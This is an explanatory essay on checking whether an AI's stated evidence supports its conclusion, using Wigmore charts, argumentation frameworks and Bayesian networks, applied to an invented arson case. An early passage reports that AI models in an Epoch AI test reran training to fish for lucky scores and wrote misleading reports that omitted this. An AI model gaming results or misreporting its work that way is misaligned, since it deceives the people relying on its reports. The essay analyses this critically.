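# Checking whether an AI's conclusion is supported by the evidence it states

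## What does it mean for stated evidence to support a conclusion?

An argument from evidence offers statements of fact as reasons to believe a conclusion. Trials, medical diagnoses and scientific papers rely on such arguments, and AI systems now write them too. A deep research agent, for instance, is a language model that searches the web, reads many sources and writes a report with citations. Such a report can cite many sources and look careful even if its evidence doesn't support its conclusion. Lawyers and forensic scientists have worked for more than a century on how to judge whether evidence supports a conclusion. They chart the steps in an argument, build formal models of how one argument defeats another, and calculate how much a piece of evidence should change a belief.

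*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that gives a current reason for such checks on AI. The research group Epoch AI gave two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent human paper that neither had seen. Fable 5 achieved no improvement. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after the testers adjusted for how much its method slowed training. Both models struggled to make progress and reran near-identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances at a lucky score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also explained their supposedly new mechanisms in detail, though the mechanisms did little and the models' own reasoning showed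 that the ideas came from earlier work.

The write-ups left out what a reader most needed to know, though Owen and Bye judged that they "weren't directly untrue". Someone checking them sentence by sentence might have found little to correct. This evidence comes from one research task and a handful of models, so it doesn't show how common the problem is, but it does show that an argument can mislead even when most of its sentences are accurate.

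An invented case makes the possible faults easier to see. An AI system investigates a warehouse fire and reports that the owner burned the building down. Its report cites four items of evidence:

- **E1:** a neighbour saw the owner's van at the warehouse at 23:00.
- **E2:** a newspaper story also has the van there, but the story only repeats the neighbour.
- **E3:** investigators found residue of an accelerant, a liquid that makes fire spread faster.
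- **E4:** the owner raised the insurance cover three months before the fire.

The case file holds two more items, and the AI's report mentions neither:

- **E5:** a toll record puts the van 80 km away at 22:50.
- **E6:** an inventory shows that there were solvents in the building.

### Truth, authenticity, support and faithfulness

Whether the evidence supports the conclusion is a separate question from whether the conclusion is true, whether each item of evidence is real, and whether that evidence led the AI to the conclusion. A yes to one does not settle the others, because any one of the four can fail while the other three hold.

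Good evidence can support a false conclusion. Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives the example of a white wall that looks grey in dim light. The viewer thinks the wall is grey because it does look grey, and that is a good reason to think so.

Fake evidence can lead to a true conclusion. Suppose someone forges a receipt showing that a warehouse owner was in a hotel one night, and an AI system reads it and concludes that the owner was there. The owner really was there, the system relied on the receipt, and the receipt would support the conclusion if it were genuine. Language models can also produce fake evidence themselves by citing sources that do not exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes this failure from citing a real source that does not support the claim. The distinction affects how to read published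 scores. In a 2025 benchmark that the paper describes, the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search, but the benchmark assumed that the cited addresses would open.

A true conclusion can also have poor support. Suppose a constable sees a man run away and concludes that he committed the burglary under investigation. The man did run and did commit the burglary, and his running is what convinced the constable, but the argument is still bad. Roberts and Aitken point out in *The Logic of Forensic Proof*, a 2014 guide for judges, lawyers and expert witnesses, that not everyone who runs from the police is guilty of a crime, much less of the particular crime the officer has in mind. Anyone who grades an AI system only by comparing its answers with an answer key will miss this kind of bad argument, because the conclusion is correct.

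In the remaining case, the stated evidence is sound and supports the conclusion, but it isn't why the AI reached that conclusion. In *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, Turri imagines two jurors who have followed the same trial and have the same good evidence of guilt. Both correctly believe that the defendant is guilty, but one believes it because of the evidence and the other because the defendant looks suspicious. The second juror's belief lacks what philosophers call the basing relation to the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* describes this as the relation between a belief and a reason for which the person holds it, as opposed to a good reason that the person merely has.

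Faithfulness is the usual term for how closely an AI model's stated reasoning reflects what produced its answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) applies the term to citations, requiring both that the document support the statement and that the model have relied on the document. One condition can easily hold without the other, at least in small models. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) moved a model's citation for a correct answer to an irrelevant passage by pasting four of the model's own words into that passage.

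When the analyst is a machine, legal practice has better tools for checking that evidence is authentic than for checking that it supports the conclusion. Tombs (2026), in *AI-Assisted Evidence and the Dossier Space Experiment*, argues that the existing rules secure the origin and integrity of computer evidence but rely on questioning witnesses to test the reasoning, and nobody can cross-examine an AI system as they would an expert. Tombs wants professionals to ask whether they can reconstruct the steps from the material to the conclusion. That is sensible but not sufficient, because anyone can reconstruct the constable's reasoning even though it is weak.

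### Entailment and support that new information can defeat

Premises entail a conclusion when they cannot all be true while the conclusion is false. For example, "All men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man" entail "Socrates is mortal." Anyone who rejects the conclusion must also reject at least one premise to be consistent. Logicians call entailment monotonic because adding premises never undoes it.

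Evidence about what happened on a particular night rarely works like this. Roberts and Aitken return to the example of the person who runs. People who run from the police often have something to hide, and D ran from a police officer, so it is reasonable to infer that D has something to hide. If we then learn that D has a phobia of uniforms, partly because D comes from a country where corrupt police extort money from innocent people, both premises are still true. D might still be hiding something, but the running no longer gives much reason to think so.

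Support of this sort is defeasible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* describes it as a tentative relation, in which true premises can support a false conclusion and additional information can defeat the support. Nearly every conclusion drawn from evidence could be false even if the evidence is true, so that possibility alone is not a flaw in an AI's report. The useful questions are how strong the support is and whether any other information that was available defeats it.

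Strength matters because defeasible support comes in degrees, as entailment does not. Roberts and Aitken allow that D's flight, taken alone, might make it more likely than not that D has something to hide. Hardly anyone would say that it proves the point beyond reasonable doubt. The same facts can therefore be enough for a cautious conclusion and far too little for a bold one. (A likelihood ratio puts a number on that strength, by comparing how probable the evidence is under rival hypotheses.)

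A defeater is a reason to doubt an argument. A *rebutting* defeater supports the opposite conclusion, while an *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. Pollock imagines someone who has seen many swans, all white, and concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, says that some are not, which is a rebutting defeater. Then Simon, whom the swan-watcher trusts, says that Herbert is incompetent. This is an undercutting defeater for Herbert's claim, because Simon has said nothing about swans, and Herbert might even be right by accident, but his saying so is no longer a good reason to believe it. The swan-watcher's first argument then stands again.

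Whether an argument holds up depends on the other arguments around it, including replies to objections against it, so a checker cannot tell by looking at one step in isolation.

### Three faults, and where they lie in the warehouse report

An unsupported leap is a step whose conclusion is stronger than its stated premises warrant, or that needs an unstated premise. Li (2026), in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research*, uses the term "claim drift" for moving from a claim that the evidence supports to a stronger one that it does not. Suppose that an AI system proposes a drug combination and laboratory assays favour it. The system can justifiably say that the combination has support under the conditions of those assays, but not that it is a clinically validated therapy. Li's paper is a conceptual framework and does not measure how often claim drift happens, but pairing each supported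 claim with a stronger, unsupported one, as it does, is a good way to make a leap visible.

Missing premises are harder to pin down, because ordinary reasoning leaves out so much. When A asks B for the time, an onlooker infers that A has no watch. Roberts and Aitken point out that the onlooker is assuming that a person wearing a watch does not need to ask. A background rule like this, which connects the evidence to the conclusion, is called a generalisation, or warrant. It can be sound or silly, whatever the quality of the evidence. Turri describes a juror who knows of a motive, a threat, several eyewitnesses and fingerprints on the weapon, but who relies on a tea-leaf reading to conclude that these facts point to guilt.

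Taken literally, the definition would count almost every inference as a leap, since almost all of them leave some generalisation unstated. The omissions that matter are generalisations a reasonable reader might reject, and reasonable readers will disagree about which those are. Roberts and Aitken advise against deciding too early that a generalisation is safe to leave unexamined. For example, a generalisation about how people tell the time can go out of date, since people used to carry watches on chains and many now look at a phone.

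The warehouse report makes several inferences that its evidence doesn't fully support. The neighbour saw a van, and inferring that its owner was there relies on the generalisation that people usually drive their own vans. That is reasonable, but an employee or a thief could have been driving. Inferring arson from the owner's presence requires much more evidence, including the time the fire began, which none of the four cited items gives. The larger insurance policy shows that the owner stood to gain, but many people raise their cover for innocent reasons. Even a reader who accepts all four items would not be justified in stating the conclusion so firmly.

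Double counting means treating items that share a source or a cause of error as if they were independent. In the warehouse report, counting the neighbour's sighting (E1) and the newspaper story (E2) as two sources for the van's presence is double counting, because the story relies on the neighbour's account. If the neighbour mistook a similar van for the owner's, the newspaper is wrong too. The story does show that the neighbour gave a reporter the same account, which may count for a little, but it doesn't add a second witness. The accelerant residue (E3) came from the site and doesn't depend on the neighbour, so it is fair to count it alongside the sighting, whatever it turns out to be worth. Someone has to read the newspaper story to see where it got its information, because the number of citations doesn't show whether they are independent.

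Two pieces of evidence can share a cause of error even if neither copies the other. For example, two witnesses who never met may both have misread a number plate because the same street lamp was broken.

Ignored contrary evidence is evidence against the conclusion that was available but that the author left out or gave no weight. Sometimes the author has seen it, as in Epoch AI's test, where some reruns showed no gain from the method and the write-ups said little or nothing about them. An AI agent can also miss such evidence because of how it searches. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how an early document in favour of a claim can lead an agent to make similar queries and find more documents on the same side, until it stops searching before it finds any counterevidence. Every citation in the finished report may still be accurate. In the paper's experiment,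 two open models, neither near the frontier, searched the same sets of studies with either the supporting or the opposing studies listed first. The order shifted the average direction of the evidence they read by about 0.24 on a scale from −1 to 1.

The warehouse report leaves out one item of each kind that Pollock distinguishes. The toll record (E5) rebuts the claim that the van was at the warehouse at 23:00. A van can't cover 80 km in ten minutes, so either the neighbour or the record is wrong. The record does not clear the owner, who could have travelled another way or paid someone else to set the fire. The inventory (E6) gives no reason to think the fire was an accident, but it undercuts the step from accelerant residue to a deliberate fire, because solvents in the building could leave similar traces after an accidental one.

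The AI could honestly have questioned the toll record or the inventory. The toll system's clock may have been wrong, or another van may have carried a copied number plate, and in either case the neighbour's sighting would count as evidence again. But the report should have mentioned both items. Someone who has only the report can't detect the omission, however closely they read, because the toll record and the inventory appear only in the file. The whole file supports a much weaker conclusion, that somebody may have set the fire, the owner stood to gain from it, and the evidence about the van conflicts.

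## How do lawyers chart an argument from evidence to conclusion?

In 1913 John Henry Wigmore, an American law professor, published a method for setting out the reasoning in a whole case on paper. At the time, lawyers studied evidence mainly as a set of rules about what a jury may hear. Wigmore thought those rules were the less important half of the subject, because they don't cover what to conclude from the evidence once it is admitted. Logicians had rules for single inferences, but a trial can involve hundreds of inferences that depend on one another, and nobody can keep them all in mind at once. So Wigmore numbered every proposition and drew the links between them in an evidence chart, with the evidence at the bottom and the conclusion at the top.

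Hardly anyone used Wigmore's charting method. Its notation had 22 symbols for the strength of evidence alone, and Leclerc, Vergès and Vial (2022), in *Turning a graphical method of evidential reasoning into an operational tool*, report no sign that judges, its intended users, ever relied on it. Interest revived in the 1980s among lawyers and others. Schum (2013), in *Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence*, recalls coming to Wigmore from research on probability and finding answers to questions that were still troubling researchers in the 1960s. Schum simplified the method for the textbook *Analysis of Evidence* with Terence Anderson and William Twining, who taught it to law students. Roberts and Aitken follow the textbook's seven steps and estimate that about ten symbols are enough.

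### The seven steps

The analyst first chooses a standpoint, which specifies who is asking, at what stage, with what material and for what purpose. A detective on the first day of an inquiry and an appeal judge need different charts of the same case. For the warehouse fire, someone who has only the AI's report can chart four items of evidence, while someone with the case file can chart six.

The second step is to write down the proposition at the top of the chart, which Wigmore called the ultimate probandum (Latin for "thing to be proved"). The exact wording matters because similar propositions can differ in truth. If the police tortured A into a truthful confession, "A murdered V" is true, but "admissible evidence proves that A murdered V" may be false because the confession can't be used at trial. Roberts and Aitken warn that analysts easily swap one such proposition for another halfway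 through, which can introduce an unsupported leap.

Next the analyst splits the ultimate probandum into the points that together establish it, the penultimate probanda. To prove murder, the analyst must show that V is dead, that A caused the death, that A did so intentionally, and that A had no lawful justification or excuse. Each point is necessary, and the four together are sufficient. This step is easier for lawyers because the law specifies what they must prove, and Schum knows of no other field with that advantage. An AI system that reports on whether a drug works has to draw up its own list of points, and if it omits one, the argument will look complete when it isn't.

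The fourth step is to state each side's main theories of the case, which are short accounts of who did what. This is partly because there isn't time to examine every combination of evidence. With *n* items there are 2ⁿ − (*n* + 1) ways to combine two or more of them, so fifty items give about 1.1 quadrillion combinations. A theory helps lawyers pick out the few that matter. It can also lead them to miss evidence, because an item that is irrelevant under one theory may be central under another. For example, an investigator who never considers an accidental fire has no reason to open the warehouse inventory.

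The analyst does the fifth and sixth steps together, recording the evidence and intermediate conclusions in a numbered list of simple propositions, called the key list, and drawing an arrow on the chart upwards from each proposition to whatever it supports. Wigmore also wanted the key list to include the generalisation behind each link. Every line of argument must start at the bottom of the chart with something the analyst may rely on, such as testimony, a document, a generalisation or an openly marked assumption. The analyst often discovers a missing proposition while drawing a link, and so moves back and forth between the list and the chart.

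Finally, the analyst reviews the chart by reading it downwards with "because" at each link and upwards with "therefore". If "and then" fits a link better, the link describes a sequence of events and isn't an inference. Roberts and Aitken write that in a well-made chart, a conclusion with no evidence beneath it will be "floating in mid-air".

### The warehouse report as a chart

This is a key list for the AI's report on the fire, from the standpoint of someone who has the report but not the case file.

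| No. | Proposition | Rests on | Generalisation behind the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The owner deliberately burned the warehouse down. | 2 and 3 together | None needed |
| 2 | Somebody set the fire deliberately. | 4 | Accelerant residue at a fire usually comes from an accelerant that somebody used to start it. |
| 3 | The owner started the fire. | 5, 6 and 7 together | An owner who is there when a fire starts, and stands to gain from it, usually started it. |
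| 4 | There was accelerant residue at the site. | E3, the investigators' finding | Investigators usually identify residue correctly. |
| 5 | The owner was at the warehouse at 23:00. | 8 | People usually drive their own vans. |
| 6 | The fire began at about 23:00. | Nothing | |
| 7 | The owner stood to gain from a fire. | 9 | An owner with more insurance cover gains more from a fire. |
| 8 | The owner's van was at the warehouse at 23:00. | 10 and 11 separately | Witnesses and newspapers usually get such things right. |
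| 9 | The owner raised the insurance cover three months earlier. | E4 | |
| 10 | A neighbour says the van was there. | E1 | |
| 11 | A newspaper says the van was there. | E2 | |

The chart itself needs only the numbers:

```
                    1
                    ^
        +-----------+-----------+
        2                       3
        ^                       ^
        |             +---------+---------+
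        4             5         6         7
       (E3)           ^         ?         ^
                      8                   9
                      ^                  (E4)
                 +----+----+
                 10        11
                (E1)      (E2)
```

The unsupported leap is easy to see because nothing on the chart supports proposition 6, that the fire began at about 23:00. The analyst included that proposition only after asking what else would have to be true for the owner's presence to matter. A careless analyst could have drawn an arrow straight from "the owner was there" to "the owner started the fire", and the chart would have looked complete. So the method helps reveal gaps only when the analyst is already looking for them.

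Writing out the generalisations helps in a similar way. Many readers would accept "People usually drive their own vans" and reject the one about owners who are present and stand to gain, but the AI's report states neither. An inference usually depends on more generalisations than one expects. Roberts and Aitken need eleven propositions to chart the inference from someone's answering "half-past one" to its being half-past one, including that the person's watch was working, and they say the list is incomplete.

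The double counting is not visible in the chart, which shows the neighbour and the newspaper side by side, as if each separately supported the claim about the van. It becomes visible only when somebody charts where the newspaper story came from. The line from the story then runs through two new propositions, that the neighbour told a reporter about the van and that the neighbour saw the van. The line from the neighbour's own statement also runs through the second proposition.

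Schum calls information about where evidence came from, or how far to trust it, ancillary evidence. He and the statistician Jay Kadane charted the case of Sacco and Vanzetti, two anarchists executed in Massachusetts in 1927 for the murder of a payroll guard. Of the 395 items they considered, 164 bore directly on what the prosecution had to prove, and the other 231 were ancillary. One prosecution witness, Pelser, said he had seen Sacco at the scene from a factory window, but a fellow worker said Pelser had dived under a workbench when the shooting started. The fellow worker's statement isn't direct evidence of who shot the guard, but it matters a lot in judging how far to believe Pelser. An analyst who charts only the direct evidence will miss problems like this, including copied sources.

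Ignored contrary evidence can't appear on this chart either, because the analyst has only the report. An analyst who also had the case file could easily place both missing items, using two of the ways Wigmore listed for an opponent to answer an argument. The inventory of solvents is an *explanation*, because it points to another cause for the residue without disputing that the residue was there. The toll record supports a *rival* account, in which the van was 80 km away. The textbook chapter *The chart method* (2009) tells the analyst to build the strongest possible argument against the conclusion as well as for it, and to put both in one structure. An analyst who does this and then checks every item in the file against the chart will notice that the report omits the toll record.

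An item of evidence may also have no place on a chart because it is irrelevant. *A comparison of graphical methods in the case of the murder* (2024), which charts part of the evidence about the killing of Meredith Kercher, describes making such items evident as a major virtue of the method. Someone still has to decide whether an item missing from the chart is irrelevant or was ignored.

Roberts and Aitken estimate that a reasonably full chart of a decided case would contain 250 to 300 propositions and could take days or weeks to make. They advise busy lawyers to chart only the parts of a case that are pivotal or puzzling.

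### Arguments that attack each other

A chart can show an objection next to the claim it disputes, but it has no rule for deciding whether the claim still holds. Formal models of argument supply such a rule. Prakken, Reed and Walton (2003) described Wigmore's method in a logic for defeasible arguments and found that generalisations and argument schemes were crucial.

An argument scheme is a common pattern of inference with a list of critical questions, each of which points to a typical way for the inference to fail. In the scheme for witness testimony, the premise is "witness W says that P" and the conclusion is P. The critical questions ask whether the witness believes P, whether the witness's senses gave evidence of it, and whether what the senses gave evidence of really happened. Prakken, in *Analysing reasoning about evidence with formal models of argumentation*, turns the scheme into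 a chain of three steps:

1. The neighbour says "I remember seeing the owner's van", so the neighbour does remember it. This fails if the neighbour is lying.
2. The neighbour remembers seeing the van, so the neighbour saw what looked like the owner's van. This fails if, for instance, the neighbour has mixed up two evenings.
3. The neighbour saw what looked like the owner's van, so it was the owner's van. This fails if the street was too dark to tell one van from another.

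Each of these failures is an undercutting defeater. Other critical questions concern rebutting defeaters. In the scheme for expert testimony, for example, one question is whether other experts agree.

Generalisations need testing too. Prakken describes four ways to attack one, which can be applied to "People usually drive their own vans". A critic can deny that this is general knowledge, or grant that everyone believes it but reply that it is mere folk belief. A critic can also accept the rule but claim an exception, say because this owner's staff share the van. The most radical attack is to deny the rule itself, perhaps on the grounds that most vans belong to firms and employees drive them. The last two attacks carry different burdens of proof, because a critic needs evidence about this particular owner to claim an exception but not to deny the rule.

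*On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) gives a rule for deciding which arguments to accept. Dung's argumentation framework is a set of arguments and a list of which attacks which, ignoring what the arguments are about. An argument is *acceptable* with respect to a set S if, for every argument that attacks it, some argument in S attacks the attacker. F(S) is the set of all arguments acceptable with respect to S, and the *grounded extension* is the smallest set for which F(S) = S. With a finite number of arguments, one can find it by starting from the empty set and applying F until nothing changes. The first round lets in only the arguments that nothing attacks, and each later round adds any arguments whose attackers are all attacked by arguments already in the set.

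The first two of the following four arguments about the van come from the case file, and the other two are based on hypothetical new information.

- **A:** The van was at the warehouse at 23:00, because the neighbour saw it.
- **B:** The van was not there, because the toll record puts it 80 km away ten minutes earlier.
- **C:** The toll record is no guide to the time, because a technician reports that the system's clock was wrong.
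- **D:** The technician's report is no reason to doubt the record, because it concerns a different toll station.

If we consider only A and B, each argument has an attacker, because they rebut each other, so neither is accepted in the first round. F(∅) = ∅, so the grounded extension is empty. A cautious reasoner draws no conclusion from this evidence about where the van was.

We now add C, which undercuts B. Nothing attacks C, so F(∅) = {C}. A's only attacker is B, and C attacks B, so F({C}) = {A, C}. Applying F again changes nothing, so the grounded extension is {A, C}. The neighbour's sighting counts again, although nobody has learned anything new about the neighbour.

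Adding D, which undercuts C, leaves D as the only argument without attackers, so F(∅) = {D}. D doesn't attack A or B, so it can't defend either against the other. F({D}) is therefore also {D}, and the dispute about the van is tied again.

Nobody can quarrel with the arithmetic, but it depends on a judgement that the analyst made at the start, which was to treat the neighbour and the toll record as equally strong. Prakken lets the stronger of two rebutting arguments defeat the weaker. If the analyst trusts the toll record more, A no longer counts against B. F(∅) is still {D}, but now F({D}) = {B, D}, and the conclusion is that the van wasn't there. Dung's rule doesn't tell the analyst which to trust. (Some later frameworks give each argument a numerical strength, and then somebody has to supply the numbers.)

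Copied evidence can also distort the result. The grounded extension doesn't weigh claims by how many arguments support them, so a second argument from the newspaper story can't override the toll record. But suppose there are only A and B, and the analyst learns that the street was too dark for the neighbour to identify a van. This undercuts A, and B should now stand. If the analyst has entered the newspaper's copy of the neighbour's claim as a separate argument, however, that argument still rebuts B and the tie remains. To prevent this, the analyst has to record that the objection applies to the newspaper story too, which again requires knowing where the story came from.

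Missing evidence is a more serious problem, because an argument that nothing attacks always stands. If someone enters only the four items in the AI's report and raises no objections, every argument in it stands. The rule gives the same result whether no good objection exists or nobody has entered one. Finding those objections takes a great deal of everyday knowledge about vans, clocks and witnesses. Prakken (2024), in *On Evaluating Legal-Reasoning Capabilities of Generative AI*, calls acquiring such knowledge and encoding it for a machine a notorious bottleneck. This bottleneck is one reason for the interest in using language models to generate legal arguments.

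### Comparing whole stories

Charts and argumentation frameworks both break a case into small steps, so someone can check every step without asking whether the events make sense together. *A Hybrid Formal Theory of Arguments, Stories and Criminal Evidence* (Bex, van Koppen and colleagues) contrasts the argument-based approach, which weighs reasons for and against each event, with a story-based one, which interprets the evidence through accounts of what happened. According to *Stories about Evidence* (Bex and Verheij, 2020), stories keep the events coherent, both in detail and as a whole, in light of the evidence, which neither arguments nor probabilities do.

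The analyst writes down at least two scenarios and checks whether each is coherent and how much of the evidence it explains. In the AI's scenario, the owner raises the insurance cover, waits three months, drives to the warehouse late one evening and sets it on fire with an accelerant. This is coherent because the owner has a motive and a plan, and the act fits both. It explains all four items in the report, but the toll record contradicts it. In the rival scenario, solvents catch fire by accident while the van is 80 km away. This explains the residue, the inventory and the toll record, but not what set the solvents alight. It is also true only if the neighbour was mistaken and the new insurance policy was a coincidence.

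Neither scenario covers all the evidence. Comparing them also draws attention to the toll record and the inventory, because the rival scenario depends on both.

Stories can help even a reader who has no access to the file, because a scenario has consequences that one can check. Roberts and Aitken point out that if the accused handled the knife, there may be fingerprints on it. Similarly, if the owner's van was far away that evening, there may be toll or phone records, and a reader who has thought of this scenario can ask whether the AI looked for them. The reader would not have arrived at that question from a chart of the report or a grounded extension unless the analyst had already thought of an alternative.

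This approach makes it too easy to fit a story to the evidence. Suppose the owner paid an accomplice to start the fire and stayed away. This scenario explains the residue, the insurance and the toll record, and if there was a second, similar van, it could also explain the neighbour's evidence. A test based only on how much evidence a scenario explains would rank this one above both of the others, even though there is no evidence of an accomplice or a second van.

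Bex and Verheij therefore combine stories with arguments, so that an analyst also has to ask what evidence supports each event. The earlier theory of anchored narratives, by the psychologist Willem Wagenaar and colleagues, had a similar aim and used generalisations as "anchors" to tie a story to the evidence. *Arguments, Stories And Evidence* (2010) extends critical questions from single inferences to whole cases and uses them to examine the verdicts in a Dutch murder case. Asking these questions would expose the invented accomplice, but the analyst still has to think of the rival scenarios and judge how much coincidence is plausible.

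### Does a chart only record its author's opinion?

One objection to this method is that the finished chart may be no more than the analyst's opinion, because the analyst chooses the theories, words the propositions, supplies the generalisations and decides what attacks what. Supporters of the method largely accept that the chart depends on these choices. Schum and the legal scholar Peter Tillers wrote that a science of proof is "more like a map of the mind than a map of the world". Roberts and Aitken agree, and add that even one person would probably not draw the same chart twice.

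They reply that a chart makes the reasoning open to challenge. A reader who disagrees can point to a link and reject the generalisation behind it, whereas it is often hard to say exactly where a page of fluent prose goes wrong. Leclerc and colleagues similarly argue that Wigmore's method doesn't dictate a conclusion and only helps to set out clearly the reasoning someone has followed.

The reply is good for anything on the chart but much weaker for evidence that the analyst left out. If one analyst lists the newspaper story as independent support and another puts it under the neighbour, they can settle the matter by reading the story.

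Charting also doesn't help an analyst judge how strong each link is. Wigmore marked links as strong or weak, but Roberts and Aitken advise against this because a symbol can make a mere impression look like a settled fact. Without the symbols, the chart doesn't show that five lines of support may be weaker than one good witness. Two analysts could agree on every link in the warehouse chart and still disagree about whether to believe the neighbour or the toll record. To make that disagreement precise, they would need probabilities, which a Bayesian network can combine.

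## How do likelihood ratios and Bayesian networks measure support?

Two people who disagree about how far to trust the neighbour can express their disagreement in numbers. Each estimates the probability that the neighbour would report the van if it was there, and the probability that the neighbour would report it if it wasn't. If one person's estimates are 0.8 and 0.2, dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio (LR) of 4. The other person trusts the neighbour more and lowers the second estimate to 0.05, which raises the ratio to 16.

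For evidence E and two rival hypotheses, H and H′, the definition is:

LR = P(E | H) / P(E | H′)

Here P(E | H) means the probability of E if H is true. A ratio above 1 means the evidence supports H over H′, and a ratio below 1 means the reverse. If the ratio is 1, the evidence favors neither.

People often look at only one of the two probabilities in a likelihood ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) gives the example of a prosecutor who argues that a child has been abused because the child rocks back and forth, and only 3% of non-abused children do. The strength of this evidence also depends on how many abused children rock. If that is also 3%, the ratio is 1 and the rocking is no evidence of abuse.

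Bayes' rule connects the ratio to what someone should believe. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR

The prior odds are the odds on H against H′ before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. If the van had a 20% chance of being at the warehouse, the prior odds are 1 to 4. The neighbour's report multiplies them by 4, so the posterior odds are even, which is a probability of 50%. Someone who started at 1% would reach only about 4% with the same report, although it is equally strong evidence in both cases. Evidence can therefore support a conclusion that remains improbable, so an AI system that cites good evidence for a claim hasn't yet shown that the claim is likely.

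### Why experts report the ratio and leave the odds to the court

A fibre analyst can say how probable a match is if the fibres came from the suspect's jumper and how probable it is if they didn't. The prior odds that they came from the jumper depend on the other evidence in the case, most of which the analyst hasn't heard and has no special skill in judging. Mortera and Dawid (2008), in *Probability and Evidence*, add that jurors can reasonably have different prior odds, which makes those odds a poor subject for testimony. Courts therefore often instruct forensic experts to state a likelihood ratio, which here is the ratio of the analyst's two probabilities, and each juror can combine it with their own view of the rest of the evidence.

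English judges have been wary of the mathematics. In the *Adams* case, the Court of Appeal twice condemned attempts to have jurors use formulas to weigh evidence. In *R v T*, in 2010, it seemed to tell experts not to use likelihood ratios except for DNA and perhaps a few other fields with large databases. Roberts and Aitken call that position misguided, though they think the judgment has a better reading and that later cases cast doubt on the strict reading. ISO's international standard for interpreting forensic findings, *Forensic sciences* (2025), covers both opinions based directly on human judgement and opinions based on a statistical model.

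### The prosecutor's fallacy

The prosecutor's fallacy is to mistake the probability of the evidence if the defendant is innocent for the probability that the defendant is innocent given the evidence. Mortera and Dawid illustrate it with a murder on an island. One of the 101 remaining inhabitants is the killer, who left a trace with a characteristic that 0.4% of people have. The police arrest an islander at random and find that this person has the characteristic too.

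The prior odds that any one islander is the killer are 1 to 100. The killer certainly matches, and an innocent person would match only 0.4% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.004 = 250. The posterior odds that the suspect is guilty are therefore 2.5 to 1, or about 71%. Counting gives the same result. About 0.4 of the 100 innocent islanders would be expected to match by chance, and the killer adds one more match, so the probability that the suspect is the killer is 1/1.4. A prosecutor might conclude from the 0.4% figure alone that the suspect is 99.6% likely to be guilty, but that ignores the prior odds.

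The mistake may have helped convict Sally Clark, an English mother whose two baby sons died in the 1990s. A paediatrician testified that the chance of two such natural deaths in a family like Clark's was 1 in 73 million, a figure calculated as if the deaths were independent, although genes or surroundings could have contributed to both. This figure is easily mistaken for the chance that Clark was innocent, which also depends on how rarely mothers kill two babies. With rough figures and the same doubtful assumption of independence, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the chance of a mother doing so at 1 in 100 million. Both babies would be dead under either explanation, so the deaths don't favour one over the other. The posterior odds are therefore the same as the prior odds, and natural deaths come out slightly more probable than murder. An appeal court later reversed the conviction.

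### What is a Bayesian network?

A single likelihood ratio is enough when the evidence bears directly on the conclusion. In the warehouse case the link is indirect, because the neighbour's report is evidence about the van, and the van is evidence about the owner. We can use a Bayesian network to calculate how strongly the report supports the final conclusion.

The network has a graph and a set of probability tables. Each node is a variable, such as whether the van was there, and each arrow shows that one variable depends directly on another. The arrows may not form a loop. A variable's "parents" are the variables whose arrows point to it, and its table gives its probability for every combination of their values. A variable without parents has a prior probability.

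Here is a network for part of the warehouse case:

```
             G: the owner set the fire
               |                  |
               v                  v
      V: the van was       D: the fire was      S: there were
         at the scene         deliberate           solvents inside
               |                  |                  |
               v                  +--------+---------+
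      N: the neighbour                     v
         reports the van           R: investigators find residue
```

The arrows in a Bayesian network run the opposite way from those on an evidence chart. They usually follow the process that produced the evidence. In *A comparison of graphical methods*, Dawid, Dotto and colleagues (2024) consider this direction more stable and easier to specify. For example, it is easier to say how often a neighbour would notice a van than how often a neighbour's report means that an owner is guilty. Once the network is specified, software can calculate in either direction.

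To get the probability of any complete set of values, one multiplies the entries from the tables, one for each variable:

P(G, V, N, D, S, R) = P(G) × P(V | G) × P(N | V) × P(D | G) × P(S) × P(R | D, S)

Mathematicians call this factorisation, and it reduces the number of probabilities needed. Six yes-or-no variables have 64 possible combinations, so treating each combination separately would require 63 probabilities, while this network requires twelve.

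The saving comes from the arrows the analyst left out, and each omission is an assumption. No arrow runs from G to N, for example, so the analyst is assuming that the owner's guilt can affect the neighbour's report only through the van. That would be wrong if a guilty owner had paid the neighbour to keep quiet.

Dawid and colleagues describe a routine for finding out what such a graph assumes. To check whether A and B are independent once C is known:

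1. Delete every variable except A, B, C and those from which one can reach them by following arrows.
2. Draw a line between any two remaining variables that have a child in common, and then remove all the arrowheads.
3. Look for a path from A to B that avoids C. If there isn't one, A and B are conditionally independent given C.

The neighbour's report and the residue are conditionally independent given G, because every path between them passes through G. An analyst can therefore multiply their likelihood ratios for the owner's guilt. A newspaper story copied from the neighbour would not be conditionally independent of the neighbour's report, because the network would have to include an arrow from N to the story.

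More surprisingly, the routine's result for D and S depends on whether anyone has looked for residue. If nobody has, step 1 deletes R and leaves no path between D and S, so learning about the solvents gives no reason to change one's mind about whether the fire was deliberate. Once investigators have found residue, R stays in the graph, and step 2 draws a line between D and S because both are parents of R. The solvents are then relevant because they could explain the residue without arson. Statisticians call this "explaining away", and it is how a network represents the undercutting defeater in the inventory.

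### The neighbour's report in numbers

The following numbers are invented. Before the neighbour's report, the probability that the owner set the fire is 12.5%, or odds of 1 to 7. The van is at the warehouse with probability 0.9 if the owner set the fire and 0.1 if not. This gives the 20% prior for the van, since 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.875 × 0.1 = 0.2. The neighbour reports the van with probability 0.8 if it was there and 0.2 if it wasn't.

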